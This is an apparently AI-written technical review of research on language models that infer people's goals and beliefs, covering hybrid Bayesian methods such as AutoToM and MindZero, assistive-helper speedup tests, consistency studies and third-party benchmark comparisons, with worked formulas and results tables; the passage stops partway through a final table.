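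The columns do not all cover the same items. The original maze figures are for all 99 animations. For the food trucks, the planner's figures are for averages over the seven types, while the movement-based weights were tested on 73 individual scenarios, which are harder to predict. Baker and colleagues also fitted those weights, and their planner's β, to the human ratings.

With these allowances, AutoToM comes fairly close to the hand-built planner on goals and desires. No one had to write a planner or assign penalties to the agent's steps. GPT-4o's general knowledge of what a hungry student would do worked almost as well as calculating shortest paths. The maze result is the less impressive of the two because the rule based on movement alone did at least as well there.

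Beliefs were harder to infer, as they had been for the original model. Seven animations with three belief ratings each give only 21 data points. If we treat them as independent, a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about 0.44 to 0.88. The experiment is too small to show whether AutoToM infers beliefs better than a rule based on movement.

A correlation also measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If AutoToM's probabilities were all twice as far from 50% as people's, the correlation could still be perfect, but AutoToM would stop much earlier than it should. Justifying a cut-off near 64% would require checking that about 64% of the answers AutoToM gives with roughly that much confidence are right. The benchmark averages and the correlations don't test this. Another experiment used AutoToM's guesses about a person's goal to guide a simulated household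 helper, and measured how much time the help saved.

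## MindZero: training a model to infer goals in time to help

Benchmark questions come after the story is over and usually list the possible answers, but a household helper has to infer a person's goal while she is still acting, without such a list. If a woman takes two forks from a drawer, the helper has to list what she might be doing, estimate how likely each possibility is, decide whether to fetch plates, and repeat this after her next move. A helper that commits to one goal after the first fork may load plates into the dishwasher when she wanted them on the table. Once she has laid most of the table, her goal is obvious but there is little left to do.

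### A test that measures the time saved

Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, designed a test of such help called Online Watch-And-Help. In a simulated flat, a program plays a resident who is setting a table, loading the dishwasher, stocking the fridge, preparing a meal or getting snacks. Each goal specifies how many of which objects belong where, such as two plates, two forks and two wine glasses on the coffee table. The five chores allow 661 goals. The helper sees what the resident does and can move objects too, but doesn't know the goal. Its score is the speedup:

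speedup = (steps the resident needs alone ÷ steps needed with the helper) − 1

If a chore takes 100 steps alone and 80 with help, the speedup is 25%. A helper that gets in the way has a negative speedup. When Puig and colleagues gave a helper the true goal from the start, the speedup was 129%, so better inference could save a lot of time.

The helper must also decide when a guess is good enough to act on. The planner in Puig and colleagues' system considers small objectives, such as getting a plate onto the kitchen table, and gives each a value:

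value = P(needed) × steps saved − steps the helper takes − 5 × added disorder

P(needed) is the share of the current hypotheses in which the resident needs that objective. Added disorder is how much further the flat would be from its original state. Suppose the resident would take 40 steps to get the plate there and the helper 10, and moving the plate adds one unit of disorder. The value is then 30 × P(needed) − 15, so the helper should move the plate only if the resident needs it there in more than half of the hypotheses. If the helper can't tell whether the plate belongs on the kitchen table or the coffee table, it can still bring the plate to the resident, who has to pick it up in either case.

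NOPA predates the use of language models for this task. Its candidate goals came from a neural network trained on 6,000 simulated chores, and an inverse planner rejected those that did not fit the resident's actions. The later studies kept its helping planner and changed how the system infers the goal.

Zhang and colleagues paired that planner with AutoToM running on GPT-4o. At each step, the system multiplies each candidate goal's weight by the likelihood of the resident's latest action given that goal, drops goals with less than 10% of the total weight, and has GPT-4o propose new ones to bring the list back to 20. Taken literally, this rule would drop all 20 goals if they had equal weight, since each would have 5%. The table gives the average speedup over 20 episodes, each run three times.

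| Source of the goals | Speedup (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoToM | 27.7 |
| GPT-4o alone | 6.8 |
| Random goal | 6.3 |

The random helper slowed the resident down in half of the episodes, while GPT-4o's results were steadier. Since AutoToM used the same language model and planner, its advantage must come from how it handled the hypotheses. It weighed the goals by Bayes' rule and carried them over from one step to the next, whereas GPT-4o proposed a new list each time from the current state and action. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these two differences contributed.

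Speedup is measured in simulator steps, so AutoToM's score doesn't suffer when it makes many calls to GPT-4o while the resident stands still. A real person would not wait for those calls to finish. Zhang and colleagues left reasoning models out of the test because the models took more than a minute per step.

### Moving the calculation into training

*MindZero*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning by some of the same researchers, moves most of the heavy computation into training. A small language model reads what a person has done so far and lists possible goals with a probability for each. During training, a planner or a larger language model scores how well those goals explain the person's actions, and this score determines the small model's reward. The recordings don't need to be labelled with the person's true goal. After training, the small model writes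 the whole list in a single response, without a separate call to score each goal.

For each moment in a recording, the small model writes 32 alternative lists. The training algorithm then adjusts it to make lists like the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward for a list is:

reward = sum of q × ln(likelihood × prior) − sum of q × ln q

Here q is the probability that the small model outputs for a goal. The first sum favours goals that are plausible and explain the actions. The rest of the formula is the entropy of these probabilities, which favours spreading them out.

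These two pressures balance exactly at the Bayesian posterior. Call the product of a goal's likelihood and prior its joint weight, w, and let W be the total of the joint weights on the list. The posterior for a goal is p = w ÷ W. Replacing w with W × p gives:

reward = sum of q × ln(w ÷ q) = ln W − sum of q × ln(q ÷ p)

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It can't be negative. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Therefore:

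sum of q × ln(p ÷ q) ≤ sum of q × (p ÷ q − 1) = sum of p − sum of q = 1 − 1 = 0

Reversing the sign shows that the divergence is at least zero, and that it is zero only when q equals p for every goal. The reward then equals ln W, its highest possible value for that list.

In the earlier kitchen example, a woman walked past an apple to a closed cupboard. The joint weight was 0.05 for wanting the apple and 0.225 for wanting biscuits, where the second figure combines her two possible beliefs about where the biscuits were. The best possible reward is the log of the two weights' sum, ln 0.275, or about −1.29.

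| Stated probability of biscuits | Stated probability of the apple | Reward | Reward without the entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.55 | −2.24 |
| 0.82 (the posterior) | 0.18 | −1.29 | −1.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −1.37 | −1.57 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.49 | −1.49 |

Without the entropy term, the best strategy is always to be certain of the goal with the largest joint weight, however weak the evidence.

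The reward also affects which goals the model proposes. A list containing only the apple could score at most ln 0.05, or −3.00. Since the maximum for any list is ln W, training encourages the model to find the goals with the largest joint weights. AutoToM's utility doesn't create this incentive, because it depends only on how certain the answer is.

The derivation assumes that the listed goals are all different. If the model listed "biscuits" twice, with a probability of 0.5 each time, the formula would count the same joint weight twice and give a reward of ln 0.45, or −0.80. That is higher than the best reward for two distinct goals, even though the list leaves out the apple. The published formula doesn't prevent this, but the household prompt does include an instruction to give diverse goals.

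### Questions about goals and beliefs

*MindZero* reports results on all 600 questions of MMToM-QA, the benchmark about people searching a flat. The table shows the percentage of questions each backbone model answered correctly on its own, when used in the two earlier hybrids, and after MindZero's training. Qwen3 is a family of open models from Alibaba.

| Backbone | Alone | ThoughtTracing | AutoToM | MindZero |
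|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.8 | 43.5 | 51.0 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | 44.3 | 54.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.8 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 54.5 | 59.8 | 67.5 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2 | 72.3 | 80.2 | – |

With the same small backbone, MindZero beat AutoToM by 18 to 27 points and needed far less computation per question, about a fourteenth as much with Qwen3 4B. However, AutoToM with Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in the table. The researchers' claim that MindZero "consistently outperforms all test-time scaling baselines", meaning the methods that do their extra work when a question arrives, is therefore true for a given small backbone but not across different backbones.

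The researchers also trained the small models for this test, using 4,866 examples from the benchmark's own training videos and giving each example two options to match the test's format. AutoToM and ThoughtTracing had no such training. BIP-ALM, which did learn from simulated searches like these, had already reached 76.7% in 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model, so MindZero's accuracy is not new for a small model with special training. MindZero's advance is that its training does not need the goals and beliefs that BIP-ALM's training examples included.

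Qwen3 235B supplied the likelihoods and priors for the household training, though it answered only 54.5% of the questions correctly on its own and 67.5% as AutoToM's backbone. All three small models trained on its judgements did better than that. GPT-4o's ratings in LIMP were likewise more useful than its direct answers. MindZero's results suggest that a small model trained on such ratings over many examples can make inferences that the larger model makes poorly.

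The other question set used a ten-by-ten grid with eight coloured objects. A simulated person wants to put two of them side by side, and the model is given a picture of the path so far. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that accepts images answered 37.7% of the 300 two-option questions correctly before MindZero training, which is worse than guessing, and 95.0% afterward. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.7%, and neither AutoToM nor ThoughtTracing exceeded 64% with any backbone. Inverse planning is easy to learn on this grid, though, because one planner supplied the likelihoods and another controlled the person.

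### From better guesses to faster chores

The live tests used the same grid world and a version of Online Watch-And-Help with four chores. In the household tests, each model proposed ten goals at every step, and Puig and colleagues' planner acted on them. In the grid world, each model proposed two goals, and the helper chose moves according to the goals' probabilities. The figures are speedups in percent, and the grid-world tests used the versions of Qwen3 that read images.

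| Source of the goals | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| MindZero (Qwen3 4B) | 19.1 | 23.0 |

The household comparison with Gemini 3 Flash is close to a tie, because 1.4 points is a small difference over 16 test episodes. The improvement over the untrained Qwen3 4B is much more convincing and took only 20 training episodes (968 steps). Llama 3.1 8B improved by a similar amount, from 1.7% to 17.4%. Llama 3.2 3B, the best of the three at answering questions, reached only 4.3%. It couldn't write a list of goals in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on lists from the untrained Llama 3.1 8B. They think it learned the format but also learned to make similarly poor guesses.

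In the grid world, the large models failed because their guesses about the goal kept changing. The helper turned towards one object, then another, and the task ended before it had picked anything up. A model whose top guess changes at every step is of little use to a helper, even if it is often right.

The researchers also retrained Qwen3 4B for the household without certain parts of the method.

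| Version | Speedup (%) |
|---|---|
| Full MindZero | 19.1 |
| No judgement of how plausible each goal is | 17.0 |
| One hypothesis instead of ten | 10.3 |
| No entropy term | 5.2 |

The plausibility judgement, which acts as the prior, is meant to stop the model from proposing goals that include every object in the flat. Such a goal fits almost anything the resident picks up, so the scoring model rates the actions as likely. MindZero's scoring prompts resemble AutoToM's, which don't penalise vague hypotheses, so the prior has to penalise them, as the likelihood normally would.

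The derivation predicts the large drop without the entropy term, since the reward then favours complete certainty. It is harder to explain why this version did worse than the one with a single hypothesis, because in theory both should learn to assign all probability to the best guess. The five-point gap may reflect unstable training or the small number of test episodes.

### Twelve people at a simulated flat

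In the human study, 12 students at Johns Hopkins University took the resident's place through a computer interface and completed four chores from the test set. They worked alone or with a helper whose goals came from one of three models. The table gives the average number of steps for each chore.

| Chore | Alone | Qwen3 4B | MindZero | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
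| B | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| C | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| D | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |
| Average speedup | – | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

MindZero saved steps on all four chores, while the untrained version of the same model slowed people down on two. A paired t-test on the four speedups gives p = 0.03 for the difference between the two helpers. This is reasonable evidence that training on simulated residents carries over to real people, at least for chores of the same kind.

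The comparison with Gemini is much less informative. *MindZero* reports that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24) and calls the two systems comparable. The p-value matches a one-sided test on the four chore averages; the usual two-sided test would give about 0.49. With only four pairs of numbers, even a large difference could go undetected. The 95% confidence interval runs from an 11-point advantage for MindZero to a 19-point advantage for Gemini. The conference slides for *MindZero* report that the system had the best speedup with both simulated and real humans, but Gemini's average was higher with real humans. MindZero's practical advantage is that a four-billion-parameter open model can run on local hardware, which matters for a system that watches people at home.

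### What the researchers supplied in advance

MindZero needs no labels, but its prompts contain a lot of information about the possible goals. The household prompt lists five types of task, 11 types of object and five destinations, and the model must build every goal from these lists. The prompt also specifies that the person will stick to one task and take everything to the same place. Someone who stopped laying the table to put the milk away would break that rule, and would also be handling an object that isn't listed. *NOPA* had a similar closed set of goals, so this is partly a limit of the test. A robot in a real home has no such list. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) treats building the set of goals as a problem the robot must solve before it can infer anything, and describes the notion of a goal as under-defined because goals can exist at different levels of abstraction.

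In the grid world, MindZero's prompt included a hint that the other models didn't get: the person always picks up the nearer of the two target objects first. MindZero also had to name the objects in that order. The researchers had programmed the simulated person to behave this way, so the hint was reliable. If the person is clearly heading for the third-nearest of the eight objects, the rule leaves five possibilities for the other target instead of seven. The hint can't account for all of MindZero's success, but it makes the contrast between 23.0% and zero hard to interpret. It would have been fairer to give GPT-5.2 and Gemini the same hint.

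The main text says the household experiments used different flats for training and testing, but the appendix lists one flat in both groups, so one of the test flats may not have been new to the model.

A more basic limit is that the household reward measures agreement with Qwen3 235B's estimates of how people behave. The derivation guarantees the correct posterior only if the likelihoods and priors are correct. Several language models have wrongly judged that a person who opens a cupboard and closes it again probably wanted something inside. If the scoring model makes the same mistake, the small model will be rewarded for learning it. BIP-ALM's training at least tied its likelihoods to observed behaviour.

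The live tests also don't show how much accuracy MindZero gives up for speed. The researchers left out AutoToM and ThoughtTracing because both were too slow for real-time use. That is a fair reason not to recommend them for a robot, but the simulator could have been paused while they ran, as it was in AutoToM's own experiment. AutoToM's 27.7% gain can't be compared directly with MindZero's 19.1%, because the chores and episodes differed. A helper with a random goal gained 6.3% in AutoToM's study and lost 2.2% in MindZero's. Both systems beat that baseline by about 21 percentage points, but this comparison is too crude to settle which is better.

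MindZero hasn't eliminated explicit inference either, since the household helper still uses sequential Monte Carlo to maintain its inferred goals between steps. The model also has to read a record of the person's behaviour that grows during the task, and it can't represent what two people think about each other. The researchers name both as problems for future work.

### A robot that predicts its partner's moves

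*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* takes a more traditional approach, using a language model without special training and making a separate prediction for each goal. A person and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces in a 4×4×4 grid. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. Neither picture determines the whole structure, so the robot has to infer its partner's goal.

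The robot starts with four candidate pictures, each with a probability of 0.25. GPT-5.4 nano, a small and fast OpenAI model, predicts the person's moves under each candidate and scores the predictions against the actual moves. The robot updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, using these scores as likelihoods, then uses the results to plan its next move and talk to the person. An ordinary program checks that each move is physically possible and returns an explanation if it isn't.

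As the method is described, each comparison covers everything the person has done so far. If the robot then multiplies the result by its previous probabilities, as the printed version of Bayes' rule requires, it counts the early moves more than once. This would make the robot too confident, as double counting can in ThoughtTracing.

Five graduate students tried the full system, a version without goal inference, and a pair of policies that had learned the game by playing with each other. Trust scores averaged 68.6 before the experiment.

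| Robot | Average steps | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Policy learned through self-play | 10.2 | 57.1 |

All five students finished the task with both language-model robots. Only one finished with the self-play policy. The other four gave up in frustration after 8 to 14 steps, so the policy's average is not a completion time. The same kind of policy succeeded in all ten simulated games with its training partner, taking five steps on average. Learning to cooperate with that one partner had not prepared it to work with people.

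The benefit of goal inference itself is the difference between 5.2 and 6.4 steps, which could easily be due to chance with only five participants. The average probability of the correct picture rose after each update, but the robot made only two updates per task, and the true goal was always among its four candidates. The students could also speak to the robot, so it did not have to rely on their moves alone.

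## Does a language model predict behaviour consistently enough to be inverted?

LIMP, LAIP, AutoToM and MindZero's household training all use a language model to estimate how likely an action would be if a person had a certain goal or belief. Bayes' rule gives a sound posterior only if these estimates form a consistent account of behaviour. If a language model predicts that a hungry man will take the nearest food in one story but walk past it in an equivalent story, the posterior will depend on which story the model is given, even if the Bayesian calculation is exact.

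Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested GPT-4o for this kind of consistency. They define theory of mind as a causal model that can be used both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. A language model with strange ideas about people could still pass their main test, as long as its explanations of behaviour agreed with its own predictions. This makes the test less vulnerable to memorised answers than the classic false-belief stories, which language models sometimes recognise. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reports that the models' written reasoning can include phrases like "this is a classic example of a false belief test".

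### Asking the same question in both directions

In the first setting, John is standing in the corner of a large room, with a closed box within reach and a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. John has a belief about what is in each, which may be wrong, and he likes apples, oranges or both. Nine possible pairs of contents, nine pairs of beliefs and three sets of tastes make 243 combinations. For each one, the researchers gave GPT-4o this information and asked which container John would choose. They used the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket" as action likelihoods.

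The second setting has the same logical structure, with a long wait in place of the walk to the basket. Alex is at a film festival where one film starts in five minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture of the two. Both last two hours, so he can't see both.

The researchers then told GPT-4o which option the person chose and asked it to infer his tastes, his beliefs or both. They asked each question in a separate request. If GPT-4o used one causal model throughout, its direct answers should match those calculated from its predictions using Bayes' rule.

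Suppose John walks to the basket, correctly believing that it holds apples and the box holds oranges. The predictions and direct answers in this table are invented, and the inversion uses the same prior for each set of tastes.

| John's tastes | Predicted probability of choosing the basket | Posterior from Bayes' rule | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes both fruits | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Likes only apples | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
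| Likes only oranges | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The predictions imply that John likes only apples, but the direct answer is that he probably likes both. The researchers compared the implied and direct answers for every case and calculated the correlation between the two sets of probabilities.

They also used a more lenient measure, called validity, which doesn't require the language model to reason by Bayes' rule. A direct answer is valid if the model, given the mental state in that answer, predicts the action that John took. Here the direct answer fails, because GPT-4o would predict that a man who likes both fruits will use the box. "Likes only apples" would pass, whatever its exact probability.

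### How far the two directions disagreed

The correlations in the next table come from *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a short report on the same experiment. The validity scores for the containers come from an earlier draft of the full paper by Muchovej and colleagues.

| Mental state | Correlation: containers | Correlation: films | Validity: containers (%) | Validity: films (%) |
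|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes | Not positive | 0.57 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| Beliefs | Not positive | 0.03 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Both together | Not positive | 0.13 | 55.6 | 88.9 |

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are unrelated to its inferences. This conclusion is too strong for the films, where the correlation for tastes was moderate and validity was above 80% throughout.

The validity scores are also hard to interpret without knowing the possible range. If GPT-4o gave the same answer whether John went to the box or the basket, it would score 50%, because that answer would fit one of the two actions. A perfect score isn't always possible. If John thinks the box holds both fruits, no taste gives him a reason to walk to the basket. Because of cases like this, a reasoner with sensible predictions could score at most 72% on tastes and 83% on beliefs. By that standard, GPT-4o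 did well on beliefs in the container setting and poorly on tastes. It did worst when it had to infer both, giving a valid answer in only 10 of 18 cases even though one always exists.

The low correlations for beliefs may come from a difference in priors rather than inconsistent predictions. The inversion formula in the short report effectively gives every candidate belief the same prior, but GPT-4o's input also includes what the containers really hold. Its direct answers might be based on a prior that people usually know the contents, unless an action contradicts this. Those answers would then differ from the inversion even if GPT-4o's predictions were perfectly consistent. The experiment didn't measure GPT-4o's priors, so it can't rule this out.

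Still, GPT-4o's direct answers don't follow reliably from its own predictions. This is an argument for hybrids, because a program that applies Bayes' rule to the predictions ensures that the answers follow from them. It also fits the results for LIMP, in which GPT-4o did much better when it rated actions than when it named mental states. But the argument depends on the predictions being good, and the comparison between the two settings casts doubt on that.

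### The same choice with films instead of fruit

The earlier draft by Muchovej and colleagues compares GPT-4o's predictions with a simple model of a sensible person. The two agreed in 87.2% of the container cases but only 60.1% of the film cases. Even the higher figure is modest, because a rule that always predicted "box" would agree with the simple model 85.2% of the time. John has a reason to cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does, which is true in just 36 of the 243 cases.

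The draft also reports that GPT-4o's agreement with a rule that always picks the easier option was 74.1% for containers and 45.3% for films. Together, these percentages show what kind of mistakes GPT-4o made.

| GPT-4o predicts the longer walk or wait | Containers | Films |
|---|---|---|
| When the person has a reason for it | 34 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| When he has no reason for it | 29 of 207 | 97 of 207 |

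Almost all of GPT-4o's mistakes were predictions that someone would go to extra trouble for no benefit. These mistakes were more than three times as common with films, where they also make validity easier to achieve because more mental states lead GPT-4o to predict the later film.

A hybrid would carry these mistakes into its posterior. Suppose it treats all 243 cases as equally likely, counts each prediction as yes or no, and sees a person take the option that takes more effort or time. Applying Bayes' rule correctly would then give a probability that the person had a reason of 34 ÷ (34 + 29), or 0.54, for containers and 36 ÷ (36 + 97), or 0.27, for films. The sensible-person model would give 1 for both.

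GPT-4o's direct inferences also changed between settings. Muchovej and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between the two settings for beliefs, but only 0.39 for beliefs and tastes together and 0.18 for tastes alone. The correlation for predicted actions was 0.48. A change of setting can therefore affect both direct prompting and explicit inversion.

The two settings may not be as equivalent as the researchers intended. Walking fifty steps is a nuisance, but someone at a festival might welcome a 90-minute wait as a chance to have dinner. Also, in the prompts printed in the short report, GPT-4o had to say which container John *would* take fruit from, but which screening Alex *should* go to. The second question could be a request for advice, and good advice depends on both what Alex believes and what the films really are, which the prompt reveals. Some of the apparent inconsistency may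 come from this difference in wording.

### Consistency in newer models

The researchers tested only one language model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. The experiment's worlds have two options and three sets of tastes, far fewer than a story like Tom's. Muchovej and colleagues expected other language models to perform similarly, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on a newer one. Their method needs the probabilities of individual words, which some companies don't provide, so they could not test Claude 3.5.

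The closest later evidence comes from studies of probability in general. Filbry and colleagues had language models play Twenty Questions about animals, and compared the models' stated probabilities with those calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the models' own likelihoods. Without reasoning, the two sets of probabilities soon diverged, as they had in the same team's protein task. Reasoning brought them closer for all three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

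Filbry and colleagues also found that when they asked about related future events in separate chats, the answers broke basic rules of probability more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, a model might give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Within one conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Hybrids often rely on separate requests. LAIP, as Gelpí and colleagues describe it, makes a separate call for each hypothesis. Using a single conversation could make the likelihoods more consistent with each other, but the language model could also adjust later estimates to suit earlier ones.

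In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested more recent models with separate requests. In one type of question, the model sees a news source's track record and estimates the probability that a claim is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability of the claim if the source is careful or careless. If a model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, and puts the claim at 90% if so and 50% if not, its direct estimate for the claim should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same kind of sum.

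The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their computed answers by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging over several wordings would not remove them. These inconsistencies were typically equivalent to seven to nine percentage points for a probability near 50%. Every model's gap was close to zero on self-contained calculations in which the prompt gave every number. Gemini and Haiku had much larger gaps when they had to judge a chain of claims from verbal descriptions, which is closer to their task in a hybrid. DeepSeek's persistent errors, however, appeared even in questions that stated every probability.

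Potash also knew the correct probabilities and could check which answer was more accurate when the two disagreed substantially. For Gemini, the computed answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer had the smaller average error. An inconsistency is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the computed answer is more reliable.

None of these questions concern behaviour. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used real counselling and persuasion dialogues to test whether models can infer mental states from a conversation, and whether they can predict how it continues from those mental states. Hybrids need models to be good at the second task, but GPT-5 was good only at the first. It identified a speaker's mental states 93% to 95% of the time. Given only a list of those states, it picked the real continuation from four options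 15% to 17% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, picking correctly 80% to 87% of the time.

Scores below chance suggest that some feature of the wrong options led the models to choose them. GPT-4o had written those options to resemble the real continuation, and when Yadav and colleagues replaced them with excerpts from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored between 62% and 95%. They also withheld the earlier dialogue, and accuracy rose as they restored it. A hybrid normally gives its language model the story along with each hypothesis, which makes the model's task easier. Systems like LIMP could still have similar trouble, because their hypotheses may differ as subtly as these continuations did.

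### Inferring what a learner doesn't know

The results of a teaching experiment are more favourable. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), Harootonian, Ho and colleagues tested 12 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model acted as a teacher who sees a network of points with rewards. A learner who doesn't know all the connections travels from top to bottom by the best route she knows. The teacher sees her route and may reveal one connection to help her do better next time.

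In one example from the instructions, the learner earns four points and finishes at a point worth one, although a connection from the previous point leads to one worth three. She would have taken that connection if she had known about it, so she probably doesn't know it. Revealing it raises her total to six. The ideal teacher in the study uses inverse planning to work out what the learner might know, then chooses the connection with the highest expected benefit:

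benefit of a connection = sum over possible states of knowledge of P(knowledge | route) × (best score with the connection − best score without it)

Harootonian and colleagues compared the language models' choices with those of this ideal teacher and several simpler strategies. The ideal teacher best explained the choices of most models. Human teachers in an earlier study were more divided, with some reasoning about the learner and others relying on rules of thumb.

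A good fit doesn't prove that the language models inferred the learner's knowledge, as the researchers acknowledge. In the example above, a model could reach the same answer by choosing the connection between the points with the highest combined reward. Five networks in which this rule is misleading provide stronger evidence, because the ideal teacher still explained the models' choices better than the rule did. Even so, a language model could have learned a more complicated shortcut. The task is also much tidier than a story, since the prompt lists every connection and reward and states that the learner takes the best route available to her.

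Before some of the practice rounds, the researchers also asked the teacher to name three connections that the learner probably didn't know. This step had helped people teach better, even after it ended. The language models generally named sensible connections, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that such a step may help only if it is closely tied to the final choice. Hybrids like LAIP and AutoToM create that tie by using a program to compute the posterior from the language model's estimates.

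## How the hybrids fare in other researchers' tests and against newer models

Most of the scores for these hybrids come from their developers, who also chose the benchmarks and wrote the prompts for the rival methods. Other groups have begun to test the published systems. Their results are also biased, since they usually appear in papers that introduce a competing method, but they show how a hybrid performs without its developers tuning it. Three papers from 2026 compare their own methods with AutoToM, the hybrid that chooses its variables for each question.

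### AutoToM on smaller models

Liao and colleagues ran AutoToM's released code on two open models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They compared AutoToM with a plain prompt and with their own system, PIP-ToM. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MuMA-ToM (two people interacting), MMToM-QA (one person searching a flat) and the 200 Hi-ToM questions about the shortest stories. AutoToM's results with GPT-4o come from the original AutoToM paper.

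| Backbone and benchmark | Plain prompt | AutoToM | PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 81.4 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o: MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 83.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o: Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 72.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B: MuMA-ToM | 48.3 | 37.8 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B: MMToM-QA | 58.2 | 65.0 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B: Hi-ToM | 53.0 | 39.0 | 87.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B: MuMA-ToM | 47.8 | 30.1 | 83.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B: MMToM-QA | 35.0 | 62.7 | 87.3 |
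| InternVL3.5-8B: Hi-ToM | 44.0 | 34.5 | 79.5 |

With the small models, AutoToM helped only on MMToM-QA. On the other two benchmarks it scored 9 to 18 points lower than a plain prompt, and InternVL's 30.1% on MuMA-ToM is below the 33% expected from guessing. LIMP's accuracy on MuMA-ToM also dropped sharply when Llama 3.1 8B judged its actions. Both systems rely on the language model for many small judgements about what people are likely to do, and a weak model gets too many of them wrong.

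AutoToM's token use fits this explanation. On Hi-ToM, it used about 12,000 tokens per question with GPT-4o, 225,000 with Qwen and 323,000 with InternVL. AutoToM keeps adding variables and earlier events while its answer is uncertain, so it probably rarely reached a confident answer with the small models.

PIP-ToM keeps AutoToM's general scheme but adds a separate record for each character of what she saw, heard, said and did. It also turns each answer option into a structured claim that specifies whose mental state it concerns, what kind of state it is and what it is about. Hand-written rules then compare each claim with the record. A rule returns a factor above 1 if the record supports the claim, a factor below 1 if the record contradicts it, and exactly 1 if there is no relevant evidence:

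adjusted likelihood = the smaller of 1 and (language model's likelihood × product of the factors)

Suppose Mary tells Michael that the carrot is in the fridge, although she knows it isn't. A language model that failed to account for what Mary knew might rate her remark at 0.9 if she wanted to help and 0.3 if she wanted to hinder, making the probability of hindering 0.25. These ratings are invented, but PIP-ToM does use factors of 0.01, 0.08, 1 and 1.08 for the effect of a remark. Multiplying the helping rating by 0.08 and the hindering rating by 1.08 gives 0.072 and 0.324, which raises the probability of hindering to 0.82.

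The comparison between AutoToM and PIP-ToM was well controlled for the two small models, because both systems received the same event descriptions, order of options and random seeds. The smallest of PIP-ToM's six leads was 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 25.

However, PIP-ToM started with more knowledge than AutoToM. Its rules cover the kinds of question in these benchmarks, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of mental state may need new rules. When they removed the rules from the GPT-4o version, it scored 80.3% on MuMA-ToM and 83.6% on MMToM-QA, almost the same as AutoToM. Nearly all of PIP-ToM's lead on those two benchmarks therefore comes from rules that the researchers wrote by hand.

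They also built a new false-belief test from 50 Hi-ToM scenarios. In each, a character sees an object in one place, and then someone moves it to another. Each scenario has four versions, because the object can go to either of two places and the character either sees the move or misses it. All the systems used GPT-4o and nearly always identified the object's real location. On the belief questions, AutoToM answered 57.5% correctly, compared with 57.0% for GPT-4o alone and 98.5% for PIP-ToM. AutoToM got all four versions right in 18% of the scenarios and PIP-ToM in 96%.

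AutoToM did surprisingly poorly, given that it had scored 95.0% on similar questions in ToMi. It often failed even when the character watched the move, and got both of those versions right in only 34% of the scenarios. GPT-4o by itself did so in 42%. These questions are very easy in an ordinary story, so the format of the event records may have made it hard to tell who was watching. PIP-ToM has code for reading that information from the records. The test is good evidence that AutoToM is sensitive to the form of its input, but weaker evidence that it can't handle false beliefs.

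### Have newer language models closed the gap?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later language models do much better on their own than it did. The next table combines several results from Liao and colleagues.

| System | MMToM-QA: beliefs | MMToM-QA: goals | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
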